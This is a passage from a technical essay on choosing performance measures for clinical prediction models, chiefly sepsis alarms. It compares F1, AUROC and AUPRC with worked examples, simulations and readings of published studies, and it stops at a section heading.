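Lipton and colleagues prove that for calibrated probabilities, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the maximum F1. F1 is twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of the number of flagged rows and the number of positives. Flagging one more row, with probability *s* of being positive, adds 2*s* to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if 2*s* is greater than the current F1, so rows should be flagged in descending order of *s* until *s* falls to half of F1. Because F1 cannot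 exceed 1, the best threshold is never above 50%.

For model B, which has a false positive rate of *r*³ at recall *r*, F1 is 2*r* / (1 + *r* + 99*r*³). F1 peaks where 198*r*³ = 1, at a recall of 0.17. The risk of a row at the threshold is 1 / (1 + 297*r*²), which is lower than the precision because precision also counts the riskier rows above the threshold.

| Model and probability threshold | Recall | Precision | F1 |
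|---|---|---|---|
| A, 50% | 0% | undefined | 0 or undefined |
| A, 1.9% (best) | 100% | 2.0% | 0.039 |
| B, 50% | 5.8% | 75% | 0.108 |
| B, 10.3% (best) | 17% | 26% | 0.205 |
| B, 1% (the base rate) | 58% | 2.9% | 0.056 |

At its best F1, model B raises 172 true alarms and 500 false ones, and misses 828 of the 1,000 positive hours. Few hospitals would want such an alarm. Its threshold of 10.3% makes sense only if one missed case is as bad as about 8.7 false alarms (89.7 / 10.3), a weighting that nobody chose. At model A's best threshold, the ratio is about 50 for the same patients and disease. The ratio equals (2 − F1) / F1, where F1 is the model's best score, so better models imply a lower weight for missed cases. For a nearly perfect model, a miss would count about as much as one false alarm.

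Choosing between models by F1 can lead to the wrong choice. *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* (Assel and Vickers, 2025) gives the example of doctors who will do up to ten biopsies to find one more cancer. A "specific" test catches 60% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of patients without cancer, while an "extremely sensitive" test catches 99% and wrongly flags 53%. If 20% of patients have cancer, the sensitive test finds 780 more cancers per 10,000 patients but requires 4,220 more biopsies. That is about five biopsies per extra cancer, well under the doctors' limit of ten. Yet the sensitive test has the lower F1, 0.48 against 0.60.

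Researchers can give recall more weight with Fβ, in which β sets the importance of recall relative to precision, but few do. Assel and Vickers found 13,531 PubMed records for "F1 score" and 88 for "F2 score". Setting β to 2 lowers model B's best threshold to 4.3%, which treats one miss as equal to 22 false alarms, but that ratio also depends on the model. In the biopsy example, Fβ with β = 3 ranked the tests correctly at a base rate of 20% but incorrectly at 12.5%.

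### Tuning the threshold and moving the model

Trying every threshold on the test set and reporting the highest F1 overstates performance. Suppose a test set has 1,000 rows, 10 of them positive, and the scores are random. About one time in three, at least one positive ranks in the top 40 rows, which makes the best F1 at least 0.04, twice the floor.

The threshold for F1 has to come from validation data, meaning patients who are not in the test set. *AI for pRedicting Exacerbations in KIDs with aSthma (AIRE-KIDS)* (2025), a study of repeat emergency visits and hospital stays for asthma, used five-fold cross-validation on the training data and averaged the best threshold from each fold. It also compared the resulting F1 with that of flagging every child.

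A threshold chosen on validation data can also be wrong if positives are few. Lipton and colleagues describe a "winner's curse" in which a positive that ranks first by chance makes a very high threshold look best. For a model with no skill and a base rate of 1%, this risk remains until the validation set has about 9,900 rows, or 99 positives. Patient-hours are correlated, so a sepsis study probably needs more. The validation set must also have the same base rate as the data on which the model will run, so case-control samples must be reweighted.

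A threshold that worked at one hospital may give a very different F1 at the next. Here is the effect of the base rate alone, with recall fixed at 80% and the false positive rate at 10%:

| Base rate | F1 | Floor | F1 / floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.842 | 0.667 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 0.593 | 0.182 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.137 | 0.020 | 6.9 |
| 0.1% | 0.016 | 0.002 | 7.9 |

Changes in calibration move F1 as well, sometimes less than they should. Suppose a hospital keeps model B's threshold of 10.3%, but the model's stated risks near that threshold are now half or twice the true ones:

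| Stated risk | True alarms | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the true risk | 114 | 147 | 0.181 |
| Correct | 172 | 500 | 0.205 |
| Twice the true risk | 249 | 1,537 | 0.179 |

The two miscalibrated versions have almost the same F1, although one raises ten times as many false alarms as the other. The ranking, AUROC and AUPRC are identical in all three rows.

Better calibration can lower F1. Van Calster and colleagues' ovarian cancer model underestimated risk: 23% more women had cancer than it predicted. After the researchers corrected the probabilities, recall at the 10% threshold rose from 95.4% to 98.4%, but F1 fell from 0.818 to 0.756. Net benefit, which weights false alarms by their stated harm, hardly changed (0.443 and 0.444).

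### Resampling and class weights

To help a model learn a rare outcome, researchers often balance the training data. They may copy positives (oversampling), drop negatives (undersampling), create artificial positives by blending real ones (SMOTE) or give positives more weight in training. If the base rate is 1%, training on equal numbers of positives and negatives multiplies the predicted odds by about 99, so a row with a true risk of 1% gets a score of 50%. If nothing else changes, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the default threshold of 50% now flags rows with a true risk of at least 1%. Model B's recall at that threshold would rise from 5.8% to 58%, and its precision would fall from 75% to 2.9%. Its F1 would drop from 0.108 to 0.056, while the original model could reach 0.205 with a tuned threshold.

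Ventura and colleagues found the same pattern in their COVID-19 patients. They tried twelve resampling methods and kept the threshold at 50%. Recall generally rose, precision fell and AUROC hardly changed. With one undersampling method, for instance, the gap in recall between patients who died and patients who survived shrank from 0.230 to 0.043, while AUROC went from 0.945 to 0.941. Another method, Near Miss 2, cut F1 from 0.721 to 0.345 and AUROC to 0.809. That fall in AUROC, which the researchers call modest, means the share of wrongly ordered pairs rose from 5.5% to 19.1%.

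They conclude that AUROC can hide poor detection of the rare outcome, citing the kidney model, which had an AUROC of 0.928 but found only 37% of the patients who needed treatment. Most of that failure comes from the 50% threshold. Lowering it to 20%, without any resampling, raised recall to 70% and F1 from 0.439 to 0.547. At 10%, the model found 84% of the patients, with a precision of 40%.

A fairer test of resampling tunes the threshold separately for each method. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Imbalance Handling Methods in Biomedical Binary Classification*, tuned thresholds this way on validation data and then measured F1 on a test set. Their intensive-care task was to predict death, which occurred in about 6.6% of patients.

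| Training data, logistic regression | Recall | Precision | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 60% | 77% | 0.677 | 0.941 |
| Oversampling | 62% | 61% | 0.617 | 0.930 |
| SMOTE | 59% | 59% | 0.591 | 0.919 |
| Class weights | 51% | 70% | 0.590 | 0.924 |
| Undersampling | 52% | 48% | 0.500 | 0.887 |

The rise in recall mostly disappears with tuned thresholds, which suggests that the fixed threshold caused most of it. More complex models sometimes improved. For example, oversampling raised the F1 of BERT, a language model, from 0.743 to 0.780 on sentences about drug side effects, although F1 varied by about 0.03 between the five runs. Training BERT to maximise F1 directly gave an F1 of 0.781 but lowered AUROC from 0.970 to 0.900. Chen, Su and colleagues advise against undersampling and SMOTE.

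### Proper measures and the case for F1

Van Calster and colleagues wrote the overview *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, December 2025) for STRATOS, an initiative that gives guidance on statistical methods. They judged 32 measures by two criteria. Seventeen met both, fourteen met one, and only F1 met neither.

The first criterion is that a measure should be proper, meaning that no other probabilities can score better on average than the correct ones. In a test on simulated patients with a base rate of 30% and a decision threshold of 10%, the correct probabilities had an average F1 of 0.500. Doubling the log-odds of every prediction, which makes the probabilities too extreme, raised F1 to 0.562 and lowered net benefit from 0.231 to 0.204. By the half-F1 rule, F1 is highest when the threshold is half the best achievable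 F1. The best F1 in this population is about 0.56, so that threshold is about 28%. Doubling the log-odds turns a true risk of 25% into a stated risk of 10%, so the alarm goes off at a true risk of 25%, close to the threshold that maximizes F1.

F1 shares this fault with every measure of classification at a fixed threshold, including precision and recall. Van Calster and colleagues make an exception for F1 when the threshold equals the base rate. The exception held in their simulation because 28% is close to 30%, but it does not hold in general. For model B, a threshold equal to the base rate gives an F1 of 0.056, and a distorted version of the model could reach 0.205. The best F1 over all thresholds is harder to inflate because it depends only on the ranking.

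The other criterion, focus, is that a measure should describe either statistical performance alone or the value of the resulting decisions, with the costs of errors made explicit. F1 leaves out true negatives, so it treats some outcomes as more important than others without specifying by how much. The lack of a stated cost is perhaps the stronger part of this objection, because the formula for net benefit has no separate term for true negatives either.

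No one seems to have published a direct reply to the STRATOS verdict, but F1 has defenders. In *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023, revised December 2026), Sumpter credits F1 with ignoring easy negatives. In his simulations, AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.96 as he increased the number of easy negatives from 100 to 10,000, although the 1,000 difficult ones stayed just as hard to tell from positives. On a set of mammogram regions, 2.3% of them positive, two models both had an AUROC of 0.92, but their best F1s were 0.60 and 0.69.

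Sumpter also argues that the threshold with the best F1 is roughly the one that maximizes the joint probability that a random positive is flagged and a random flagged row is positive. This approximation works well when precision and recall are similar. It works less well for model B, where the joint probability peaks at a recall of 10%. F1 there is 0.167, below its best value of 0.205. Sumpter would replace F1 with a measure that also accounts for how the model ranks its false alarms.

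F1 suits tasks in which only the positives matter, such as searching for documents, or in which nobody can count the true negatives, such as finding lesions in an image. Van Calster and colleagues exclude the second kind from their criticism. The asthma study chose F1 because its programme had too few places for every child at risk, and because a model can reach perfect precision alone by flagging a single child correctly. With a fixed number of places, though, it is more direct to measure precision among the children who would fill them.

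F1 hides how many true and false alarms a sepsis model raises, which is the difference that matters most to staff. An F1 of 0.137 at a base rate of 1% can mean 800 true alarms and 9,900 false ones, or about 75 true alarms and 19 false ones. Lipton and colleagues accept that a competition may need a single number to pick a winner, but consider precision and recall more informative when reported separately. If a paper gives only F1 and recall *R*, a reader can recover the precision as F1 × *R* / (2*R* − F1).

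## Whether rare outcomes call for AUPRC instead of AUROC

F1 measures a model's performance at one threshold, while AUROC and AUPRC measure the quality of its whole ranking. AUPRC gives extra weight to the top of the ranking at any base rate, so it suits a hospital that will act only on the highest scores. Many researchers believe that AUROC misleads when positives are rare and that AUPRC should replace it, but rarity is the wrong reason to switch. A low base rate increases the extra weight on the top of the ranking, so the choice of metric matters a great deal in sepsis forecasting.

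The usual argument for AUPRC concerns the false positive rate, which divides false alarms by all negatives. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) points out that this rate can therefore stay low even when there are many false alarms, as in the first section's table. That is correct, but it concerns precision at a threshold. AUROC averages over positive-negative pairs, so every positive has the same weight however many negatives there are. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on recognising rare classes, is therefore mistaken in saying that the abundant negatives may dominate AUROC.

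### From a remark about curves to a rule about areas

Researchers most often credit the claim to *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006). It warns that ROC curves can give an overly optimistic view of an algorithm when one class is much larger than the other. Its evidence is a pair of cancer-detection algorithms that looked nearly perfect and about equally good on an ROC plot, although a precision-recall plot showed that one was clearly better and both had a lot of room for improvement.

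The paper's main theorem is that, on one dataset, one model's curve lies on or above another's in the ROC plot exactly when it does so in the precision-recall plot, whatever the base rate. Suppose model 1 has a false positive rate no higher than model 2's at every level of recall. At equal recall, both models find the same number of positives and model 1 raises no more false alarms, so its precision is at least as high. The same reasoning works in reverse. AUROC and AUPRC can therefore rank two models in opposite orders only if the curves cross.

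Davis and Goadrich give an example of such a crossing, with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives:

| | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Curve I | 0.813 | 0.514 |
| Curve II | 0.875 | 0.038 |

The model behind curve I ranks over half of the positives very high and the rest much lower. Curve II has the same AUROC and AUPRC as a model that scatters all 20 positives at random through its top 520 rows. A team that can check only 20 rows should prefer curve I, while one that must find every positive and can check 520 rows should prefer curve II.

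Davis and Goadrich recommend precision-recall curves when one class is much larger than the other. As McDermott and colleagues point out, they never say that the area under that curve is a better measure than AUROC. A reader can use the curve to check performance at the threshold of interest, whereas the area averages over all thresholds. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers, with help from a language model, and found 424 that called AUPRC better under class imbalance. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only works that do not make the claim.

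### Two models with the same AUROC

Saito and Rehmsmeier, whom *VAE-Inf* cites for the claim, drew random scores for 1,000 positives and either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. The ROC curves were the same in both cases, but at 50% recall, one model produced 160 false alarms in the balanced data and 1,600 in the unbalanced data. They conclude that ROC plots can mislead because people misread specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate. Their objection is to how people read the plot, so it doesn't settle whether AUROC is a poor way to compare models.

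A second result bears on that question. Two of the simulated models had an AUROC of 0.8, but one had good "early retrieval", meaning many positives at the very top, and the other had poor early retrieval. From the score distributions in the paper, the false positive rate at recall *r* is *r*⁴ for the first model and 1 − (1 − *r*)^(1/4) for the second. With 10,000 negatives, this gives:

| Recall | False alarms, good early retrieval | Precision | False alarms, poor early retrieval | Precision |
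|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 99% | 260 | 28% |
| 50% | 625 | 44% | 1,591 | 24% |
| 90% | 6,561 | 12% | 4,377 | 17% |

Saito and Rehmsmeier are right that AUROC is inadequate for judging early retrieval here. But AUPRC would mislead a team that has to catch 90% of the positives. The model with good early retrieval has an AUPRC of 0.51 and the other has 0.23, although the other raises a third fewer false alarms at 90% recall. The two models' curves cross at a recall of about 72%.

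Saito and Rehmsmeier also compared programs that search a worm's genome for microRNA genes, which code for small regulatory molecules. Of 13,555 candidates, 111 were positive, a base rate of 0.8%.

| Program | AUROC | AUPRC | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNAmicro | 0.886 | 0.054 | 6.6 |
| MiRFinder | 0.772 | 0.106 | 12.9 |
| RNAfold | 0.706 | 0.015 | 1.8 |

RNAmicro has the higher AUROC and MiRFinder the higher AUPRC. The AUPRC result is less certain because there are so few positives. Under the logit formula given earlier, the 95% interval for AUPRC is about 0.06 to 0.18 for MiRFinder and about 0.02 to 0.12 for RNAmicro, so the two overlap. The AUROC gap of 0.11 is more than three standard errors.

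### How the two areas weight false alarms

The identities of McDermott and colleagues, used earlier to derive the lower bound, also explain such disagreements. AUROC is one minus the average of *F*, the false positive rate at the score of each positive. If *q* is the share of all rows flagged at that score and *b* the base rate, AUPRC takes a similar form:

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − *b*) × average of (*F* / *q*).

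This holds because (1 − *b*)*F* / *q* is the share of flagged rows that are negative, which is one minus precision. The factor 1 − *b* is the same for every model tested on the same rows, so the two areas differ because AUPRC divides the false positive rate by *q*, the share of rows flagged. In AUPRC, the same false positive rate therefore counts 500 times as much at a threshold that flags 0.1% of rows as at one that flags half of them.

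The next step looks at the smallest possible improvement to a ranking. If a negative sits directly above a positive, swapping the two corrects one mistake. Suppose a model ranks ten patient-hours and the three positives come second, fifth and ninth. AUROC is 0.524 and average precision is 0.411. There are three such mistakes to correct:

| Ranks swapped | Gain in AUROC | Gain in average precision |
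|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.048 | 0.167 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.048 | 0.033 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.048 | 0.014 |

As in the earlier example of swapped rows, AUROC changes by the same amount each time, here 1/21. For average precision, moving the *k*-th positive from rank *i* + 1 to rank *i* raises the precision at that positive from *k* / (*i* + 1) to *k* / *i* and changes nothing else. With *m* positives, the gain is

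*k* / [*i*(*i* + 1)*m*],

which usually shrinks quickly further down the list.

McDermott and colleagues state as a theorem that correcting a mistake higher in the ranking always adds more to AUPRC than correcting a lower one. Average precision has exceptions, because precision can rise further down the list. Suppose a model ranks four negatives first, then four positives, one negative and one positive. Swapping the fourth negative with the positive just below it adds 0.010 to average precision, while swapping the last negative with the last positive adds 0.011. A useful model rarely produces such a list, so the theorem is still a good guide.

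AUPRC favors the top of the ranking at any base rate, and McDermott and colleagues conclude that class imbalance should not determine the choice between the measures. Imbalance does make the preference stronger, however. For the simulated model with good early retrieval, AUPRC weights the false positive rate at 10% recall about 16 times as heavily as the rate at 90% recall when half of the rows are positive, and about 600 times as heavily when 1% are. The gap between the two models' AUPRCs therefore widens, from 0.84 and 0.74 at a base rate of 50% to 0.26 and 0.03 at a base rate of 1%, while both AUROCs stay at 0.8.

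### A fairness concern

This weighting can also favour some patients over others. If one group rarely has the outcome and its scores are calibrated, nearly all of its scores are low, so the model's mistakes about that group occur where AUPRC gives them little weight. McDermott and colleagues prove that as the group's base rate approaches zero, the single correction that raises AUPRC most will almost certainly involve two patients from the other group. The proof requires perfect calibration in the low-risk group, which they acknowledge is a restrictive assumption.

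They tested the idea on simulated groups with base rates of 5% and 1% and a starting AUROC of about 0.85. In the first version, the program repeatedly corrected the mistake whose correction most raised the chosen measure, either AUPRC or AUROC. In a more realistic second version, it tried 15 random reshufflings at each step, moving scores by up to three places, and kept the best. Choosing by AUPRC mainly helped the group with the higher base rate, and in the second version the other group's AUROC fell. Choosing by AUROC improved both groups together. The simulations were very small, with 200 rows per group in the first version and 100 in the second, so the low-risk group had only one or two positives. They repeated each run on 20 random datasets, which reduces the noise but doesn't make the setting more like a hospital.

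The effect was weaker on real data. McDermott and colleagues trained models on four public datasets, one of them from intensive care, and compared groups by sex and by race. They tested whether models with a high overall AUPRC had a larger AUROC advantage for the higher-prevalence group than models with a high overall AUROC. Results were mixed when the groups had similar base rates, but AUPRC favoured the higher-prevalence group more strongly when the rates differed more. Across the datasets and attributes, the rank correlation between the prevalence gap and the size of the effect was 0.905. None of the prevalence gaps in the real data came close to the fivefold difference in the simulation.

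In the Boston data of Tuttle and colleagues, the sepsis rate was ten times as high in patients over 69 as in those under 34. A team that tuned a model by AUPRC alone might therefore improve it mostly for older patients. This can be fair when a hospital can answer only a few alarms, because it may help more people by concentrating on the group with the most sepsis. A model with a high overall AUROC can also rank patients poorly within a small group, so calculating AUROC separately for each group is a more direct check.

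### Whether rarity inflates AUROC

In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) simulated three models of different quality on 10,000 rows, of which 1%, 10% or 50% were positive. Only AUPRC changed with the base rate, and dividing it by the base rate did not make the results comparable. For the model with good early retrieval, this ratio, called the lift, was 1.7 at a base rate of 50% and about 26 at a base rate of 1%.

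Other studies had found that AUROC rises as positives become rarer. Richardson and colleagues attribute this to the kind of negatives those studies added. They demonstrated the effect on a real task, predicting which parts of an antibody bind to its target. Adding randomly chosen negatives left AUROC unchanged and lowered AUPRC, whereas adding copies of the lowest-scoring negative raised AUROC and left AUPRC unchanged.

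Critics of AUROC rightly note that easy negatives, such as the calm hours before discharge discussed earlier, can raise a sepsis model's AUROC without making any alarm more accurate. Richardson and colleagues reply that the higher AUROC correctly reflects an easier task. But a reader comparing AUROCs from two hospitals still has to find out whether the higher one came from a better model or from patients who were easier to rank.

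Van Calster and colleagues, writing for the STRATOS initiative, reject the criticism of AUROC altogether: "There are no grounds to call AUROC misleading." They argue that AUROC measures how well a model separates patients with and without the outcome, and that nobody should expect it to reflect the harm of wrong decisions. How rare an outcome is doesn't determine how bad it is to miss it. The published version of their paper, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, lists AUROC among the essential measures to report.

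Van Calster and colleagues object that AUPRC mixes separation with clinical usefulness. Leaving out true negatives implies a view about which errors matter, but AUPRC assigns no explicit weights to the harm from a false alarm or a missed case. They also argue that AUPRC has no clear interpretation. That goes a little too far, given the interpretation described earlier, but that interpretation sets the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen positive, which no hospital would do.

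### When staff can answer only a few alarms

The best argument for AUPRC is that staff are limited. A ward that can answer only five alarms a day gains nothing from ranking its low-risk patients better. Beam notes that the highest-ranked cases matter most when a health system can treat only its sickest patients. *Progress in sepsis prediction models*, a 2026 review, recommends that hospitals consider beds and staff when setting alert thresholds.

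*Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* predicted death within 30 days from the first six hours of intensive care. On the eICU data, identifying 90% of deaths required flagging 75 of every 100 patients, which the study calls impractical. Precision would be about 11%, barely above the death rate of about 9%. The same ranking was more useful for finding a small high-risk group. When the model flagged only the riskiest 10% of patients, it identified 34% of deaths with a precision of 32%.

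AUPRC emphasises the highest-scoring hours, regardless of how many alarms the staff can answer. Model B from the earlier comparison had an AUPRC of 0.148 on 100,000 patient-hours. Half of that area comes from recall below about 9%, which the model reaches after flagging its 165 highest-scoring hours. A 20-bed unit takes about 208 days to produce 100,000 patient-hours, so those 165 hours amount to less than one alarm a day. If nurses can check five alarms a day, or about 1,000 over that period, the 20% precision already calculated for the top 1,000 hours is a more useful figure.

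Richardson and colleagues suggest a partial AUROC for such cases, which uses only the part of the ROC curve below a chosen false positive rate. On the antibody data, a recent model beat a simple one by 0.02 in AUROC, 0.09 in AUPRC and 0.07 in partial AUROC up to a false positive rate of 10%. Unlike AUPRC, the partial area does not change when random negatives are added. But a limit of 10% is far too high for a rare outcome. Richardson and colleagues describe a researcher who can test only 100 of 100,000 antibodies, for whom a 10% rate would mean nearly 10,000 false positives. A limit of 0.1% would reduce that to about 100. Van Calster and colleagues object to any such limit, because the false positive rate that a hospital can tolerate depends on the base rate and on recall.

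*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both AUROC and AUPRC for a task that seeks the highest recall possible while keeping the share of false detections under a limit. It rejects AUROC because a low false positive rate does not guarantee a low share of false detections. It rejects AUPRC because that measure looks for the best precision at a required recall, the reverse of what the task needs.

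### Telling similar models apart

Researchers also use these measures to choose between versions of a model, and the differences are often small enough to be due to chance. Beam's simulations tested which measure better distinguishes similar models. They covered base rates from 1% to 50% and models with AUROCs of 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95.

AUROC had less uncertainty than AUPRC for the three weaker models at every base rate. Converted to the AUROC scale, the uncertainty in AUPRC was typically about 10% larger. AUPRC did better only for the model with an AUROC of 0.95, and only when at most 20% of rows were positive. At low base rates, AUPRC hardly changes as a weak model improves, but rises steeply as an excellent model improves. Test sets of 1,000 and 100,000 rows gave nearly the same pattern as the main simulations with 10,000.

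Beam then used the hospital readmission data to check whether this affects the choice of a real model. In each of 500 rounds, Beam trained six versions of a model, selected one by AUROC and one by AUPRC on a small validation set, and tested the selections on the remaining 80% of the records. Beam left out one round in which AUPRC had looked like the more precise measure at the start. In 281 of the other 499 rounds, selecting by either measure gave the same version. In the other 218, the version selected by AUROC had the higher test AUROC 146 times and the higher test AUPRC 134 times. The average gains were small, at 0.0037 in AUROC and 0.0017 in AUPRC.

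A team that wants a high AUPRC may therefore do better to select its model by AUROC and then report that model's AUPRC. Many of the hourly sepsis models described so far have AUROCs between 0.6 and 0.87, the range in which Beam found AUROC more precise. But the simulations assume that models improve by adding the same amount to the score of every positive, so their ROC curves never cross. When two curves do cross, as for the pair with good and poor early retrieval, AUROC may be unable to separate the models however large the test set is.

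### What the two sides agree on

Most of the disagreement disappears once someone specifies how the hospital will use the model's ranking. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC when false positives are expensive and fairness between groups is not a concern, for example in choosing molecules for costly laboratory tests. They recommend AUROC when nobody yet knows how a model will be used. Richardson and colleagues, who defend AUROC, still consider the precision-recall curve highly informative for comparing models on the same dataset. Van Calster and colleagues accept that AUROC doesn't fully describe a model's performance and that no AUROC value is enough to make a model useful.

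McDermott and colleagues also recommend AUROC when missing a case is especially harmful, such as in cancer screening. That advice is weaker because AUROC gives no extra weight to the low scores that matter most in screening. The two models with good and poor early retrieval have equal AUROCs, although one raises a third fewer false alarms at 90% recall. Comparing their false positive rates at the required recall would show the difference.

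A hospital can't choose a threshold from AUROC or AUPRC alone, since both average over all thresholds. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by also reporting precision at 90% recall. It describes a competition to detect early cancer in images of the oesophagus, with 100 normal images for every abnormal one. Precision at 90% recall was low for most entries, even though several separated normal from abnormal images well overall.

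## Reading the three numbers together in published results

Few papers on sepsis forecasting report AUROC, AUPRC, F1 and the base rate for the same rows. Readers can often work out the missing number, or at least set limits on it, which can reverse a first impression. In Ou and Li's eICU results, the AUPRC of 0.219 is at least six times the hourly base rate, though it looks like chance when compared with the 20% of stays that were septic.

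### A reading order

1. Find out what one row is (a stay, an hour, a 15-minute prediction) and what share of those rows is positive, after all exclusions.
2. Divide AUPRC by that base rate to get the lift, as *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* does for each horizon. If the paper gives precision at one threshold instead of AUPRC, divide that.
3. Compare F1 with its floor, 2*b* / (1 + *b*), the score for flagging every row.
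4. Read the AUROC from the same rows.

AUROC comes last because it helps explain the lift. At a base rate of 1%, a model that ranks 1% of the positives above all other patients and orders the rest at random has a lift of about 2 and an AUROC of 0.505. A model that ranks all patients a little better than chance can also have a lift of 2, but with an AUROC of about 0.66.

If the paper doesn't state the base rate, AUROC still sets a minimum for the lift. Dividing the earlier lower bound on AUPRC by *b*, and dropping terms that are tiny when positives are rare, gives

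lift ≥ about 0.44 / (1 − AUROC).

The minimum ratio of AUPRC to the base rate is 1.5 for an AUROC of 0.70, 2.2 for 0.80 and 4.4 for 0.90. Equivalently, the base rate can be at most about AUPRC × (1 − AUROC) / 0.44. This approximation is accurate only when the base rate is much smaller than 1 − AUROC, so the limits below come from the full formula.

### Five patterns

The first four rows of this table assume that scores follow bell curves of equal width. All five rows use a base rate of 1%, so the F1 floor is 0.02.

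| Pattern | AUROC | AUPRC | F1 | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at chance | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.02 | The ranking is random, or the labels are wrong |
| Moderate AUROC, lift near 2 | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.05 | The ranking is weak, and its top is little use for alarms |
| High AUROC, low AUPRC, high lift | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.18 | The ranking is good but the outcome is rare, so most alarms are false |
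| Good AUPRC, poor F1 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.07 | The threshold is badly placed, or the probabilities are miscalibrated |
| Impossible pair | 0.85 | 0.01 | any | The numbers describe different rows, or one is an error |

In the last row, an AUROC of 0.85 requires an AUPRC of at least 0.029. The most common innocent explanation for a lower AUPRC is probably that the base rate was calculated per patient and the AUPRC per hour.

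The model in the fourth row could reach an F1 of about 0.42, but its threshold is so low that it flags a quarter of all negatives. AUPRC and F1 alone are sometimes enough to prove that a threshold is poorly chosen. Let *f* be the highest F1 that the ranking reaches at any threshold.

1. At recall *r*, F1 cannot exceed *f*, so precision is at most *fr* / (2*r* − *f*).
2. This limit matters only when recall is above *f* / (2 − *f*). At lower recall, precision can be as high as 1.
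3. Averaging the highest possible precision over all levels of recall gives

AUPRC ≤ *f* + (*f*² / 2) × ln[(2 − *f*) / *f*].

The second term never exceeds 0.16, so the best F1 is never more than 0.16 below AUPRC. If AUPRC is 0.40, some threshold gives an F1 of at least 0.31. A published F1 of 0.07 would then have to come from a poorly chosen threshold, whatever the base rate.

### One model under three definitions of sepsis

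Dutta and colleagues tested the Epic model on the same hospital visits under three definitions of sepsis: Sepsis-3, the Adult Sepsis Event (ASE), and SEP-1, the definition behind the US government's quality measure for hospitals. Each row is one visit, and the article gives the number of septic visits beside each result.

| Definition | Base rate | AUROC | AUPRC | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 | 8 |
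| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 | 13 |
| ASE | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 | 6 |

All three rows fit the pattern of a good ranking and a rare outcome. According to the article's summary, performance was highest for Sepsis-3, the definition the hospital group had used to train the model. That is true of AUPRC, but AUROC and lift are both highest for SEP-1. Sepsis-3 has an advantage because it has more than twice as many cases. At thresholds that balance recall against false alarms, precision was 11.4% for Sepsis-3 and 6.8% for SEP-1. If SEP-1 cases were as common as Sepsis-3 cases, SEP-1 precision would be about 15% by the odds formula.

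Even so, an AUPRC of 0.16 is low for an AUROC of 0.94. If the scores followed bell curves, the three AUROCs in the table would give AUPRCs of about 0.33, 0.37 and 0.17. The published AUPRCs are all lower, and the one for SEP-1 is less than half the expected value. The training may explain this, because a model that has learned Sepsis-3 will give high scores to patients who meet that definition but not SEP-1, and under SEP-1 these patients are false alarms. Precision also never rose above 50%, even at thresholds that few patients reached.

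Within Sepsis-3, the triage categories of the emergency department show AUROC and AUPRC moving in opposite directions:

| Triage category | Septic visits | Base rate | AUROC | AUPRC | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 227 of 1,245 | 18.2% | 0.74 | 0.34 | 1.9 |
| Emergent | 2,674 of 53,647 | 5.0% | 0.86 | 0.26 | 5.2 |
| Urgent | 1,738 of 96,182 | 1.8% | 0.88 | 0.15 | 8.3 |
| Less urgent | 30 of 25,534 | 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.04 | 34 |

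The model has its highest AUPRC for the sickest patients but is worst at distinguishing which of them will develop sepsis, perhaps because so many of them have abnormal measurements. Lift exaggerates the contrast because it cannot exceed 5.5 in the first group, and the last group has only 30 cases. But the fall in AUROC from 0.95 to 0.74 does not depend on the limit on lift or the small number of cases.

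F1 misleads in the same way. The article doesn't report it, but we can calculate it from precision and recall. Over all visits, a recall of 82.4% and a precision of 11.4% give an F1 of 0.20, which is 3.5 times the floor of 0.057. For patients admitted through the emergency department, 10% of whom had sepsis, the best-balanced threshold gave a recall of 69.4% and a precision of 19.5%. The resulting F1 is higher, at 0.30, but only 1.7 times the floor of 0.18. At that threshold the model flagged 36% of these admissions.

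The results for individual predictions are harder to interpret. For Sepsis-3 within 8 hours, AUROC was 0.84. The best AUPRC, 0.05, was for a 24-hour horizon, so the two numbers can't be read as a pair. The article's main text gives no base rate for either horizon. An AUROC of 0.84 still guarantees a lift of at least about 2.7 at 8 hours, which rules out a random ranking. The 24-hour AUPRC could represent a lift of 2 or of 10, depending on what share of the 15-minute predictions preceded sepsis by less than a day.

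The 8-hour AUROC also varied with the patient's location, from 0.90 in the emergency department to 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. If positives are rare, these values guarantee lifts of at least about 4, 2.5 and 1.8, respectively. Someone planning to use the model in intensive care should start from the intensive care figures.

When Dutta and colleagues compare their results with other models, they report an outcome incidence of 9.7%, an AUROC of 0.95 and an AUPRC of 0.19 for SepsisFinder, a model from the Karolinska Institute in Sweden. These numbers can't all describe the same rows, because at a base rate of 9.7% an AUROC of 0.95 requires an AUPRC of at least 0.46. Dividing 0.19 by 9.7% therefore gives a misleading lift of 2. If the AUROC and AUPRC describe the same rows, at most 2.6% of those rows are positive, and the lift is at least 7. The likely explanation is that the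 9.7% is a share of patients or stays, while the AUROC and AUPRC were calculated over individual predictions.

### The Epic model in four health systems

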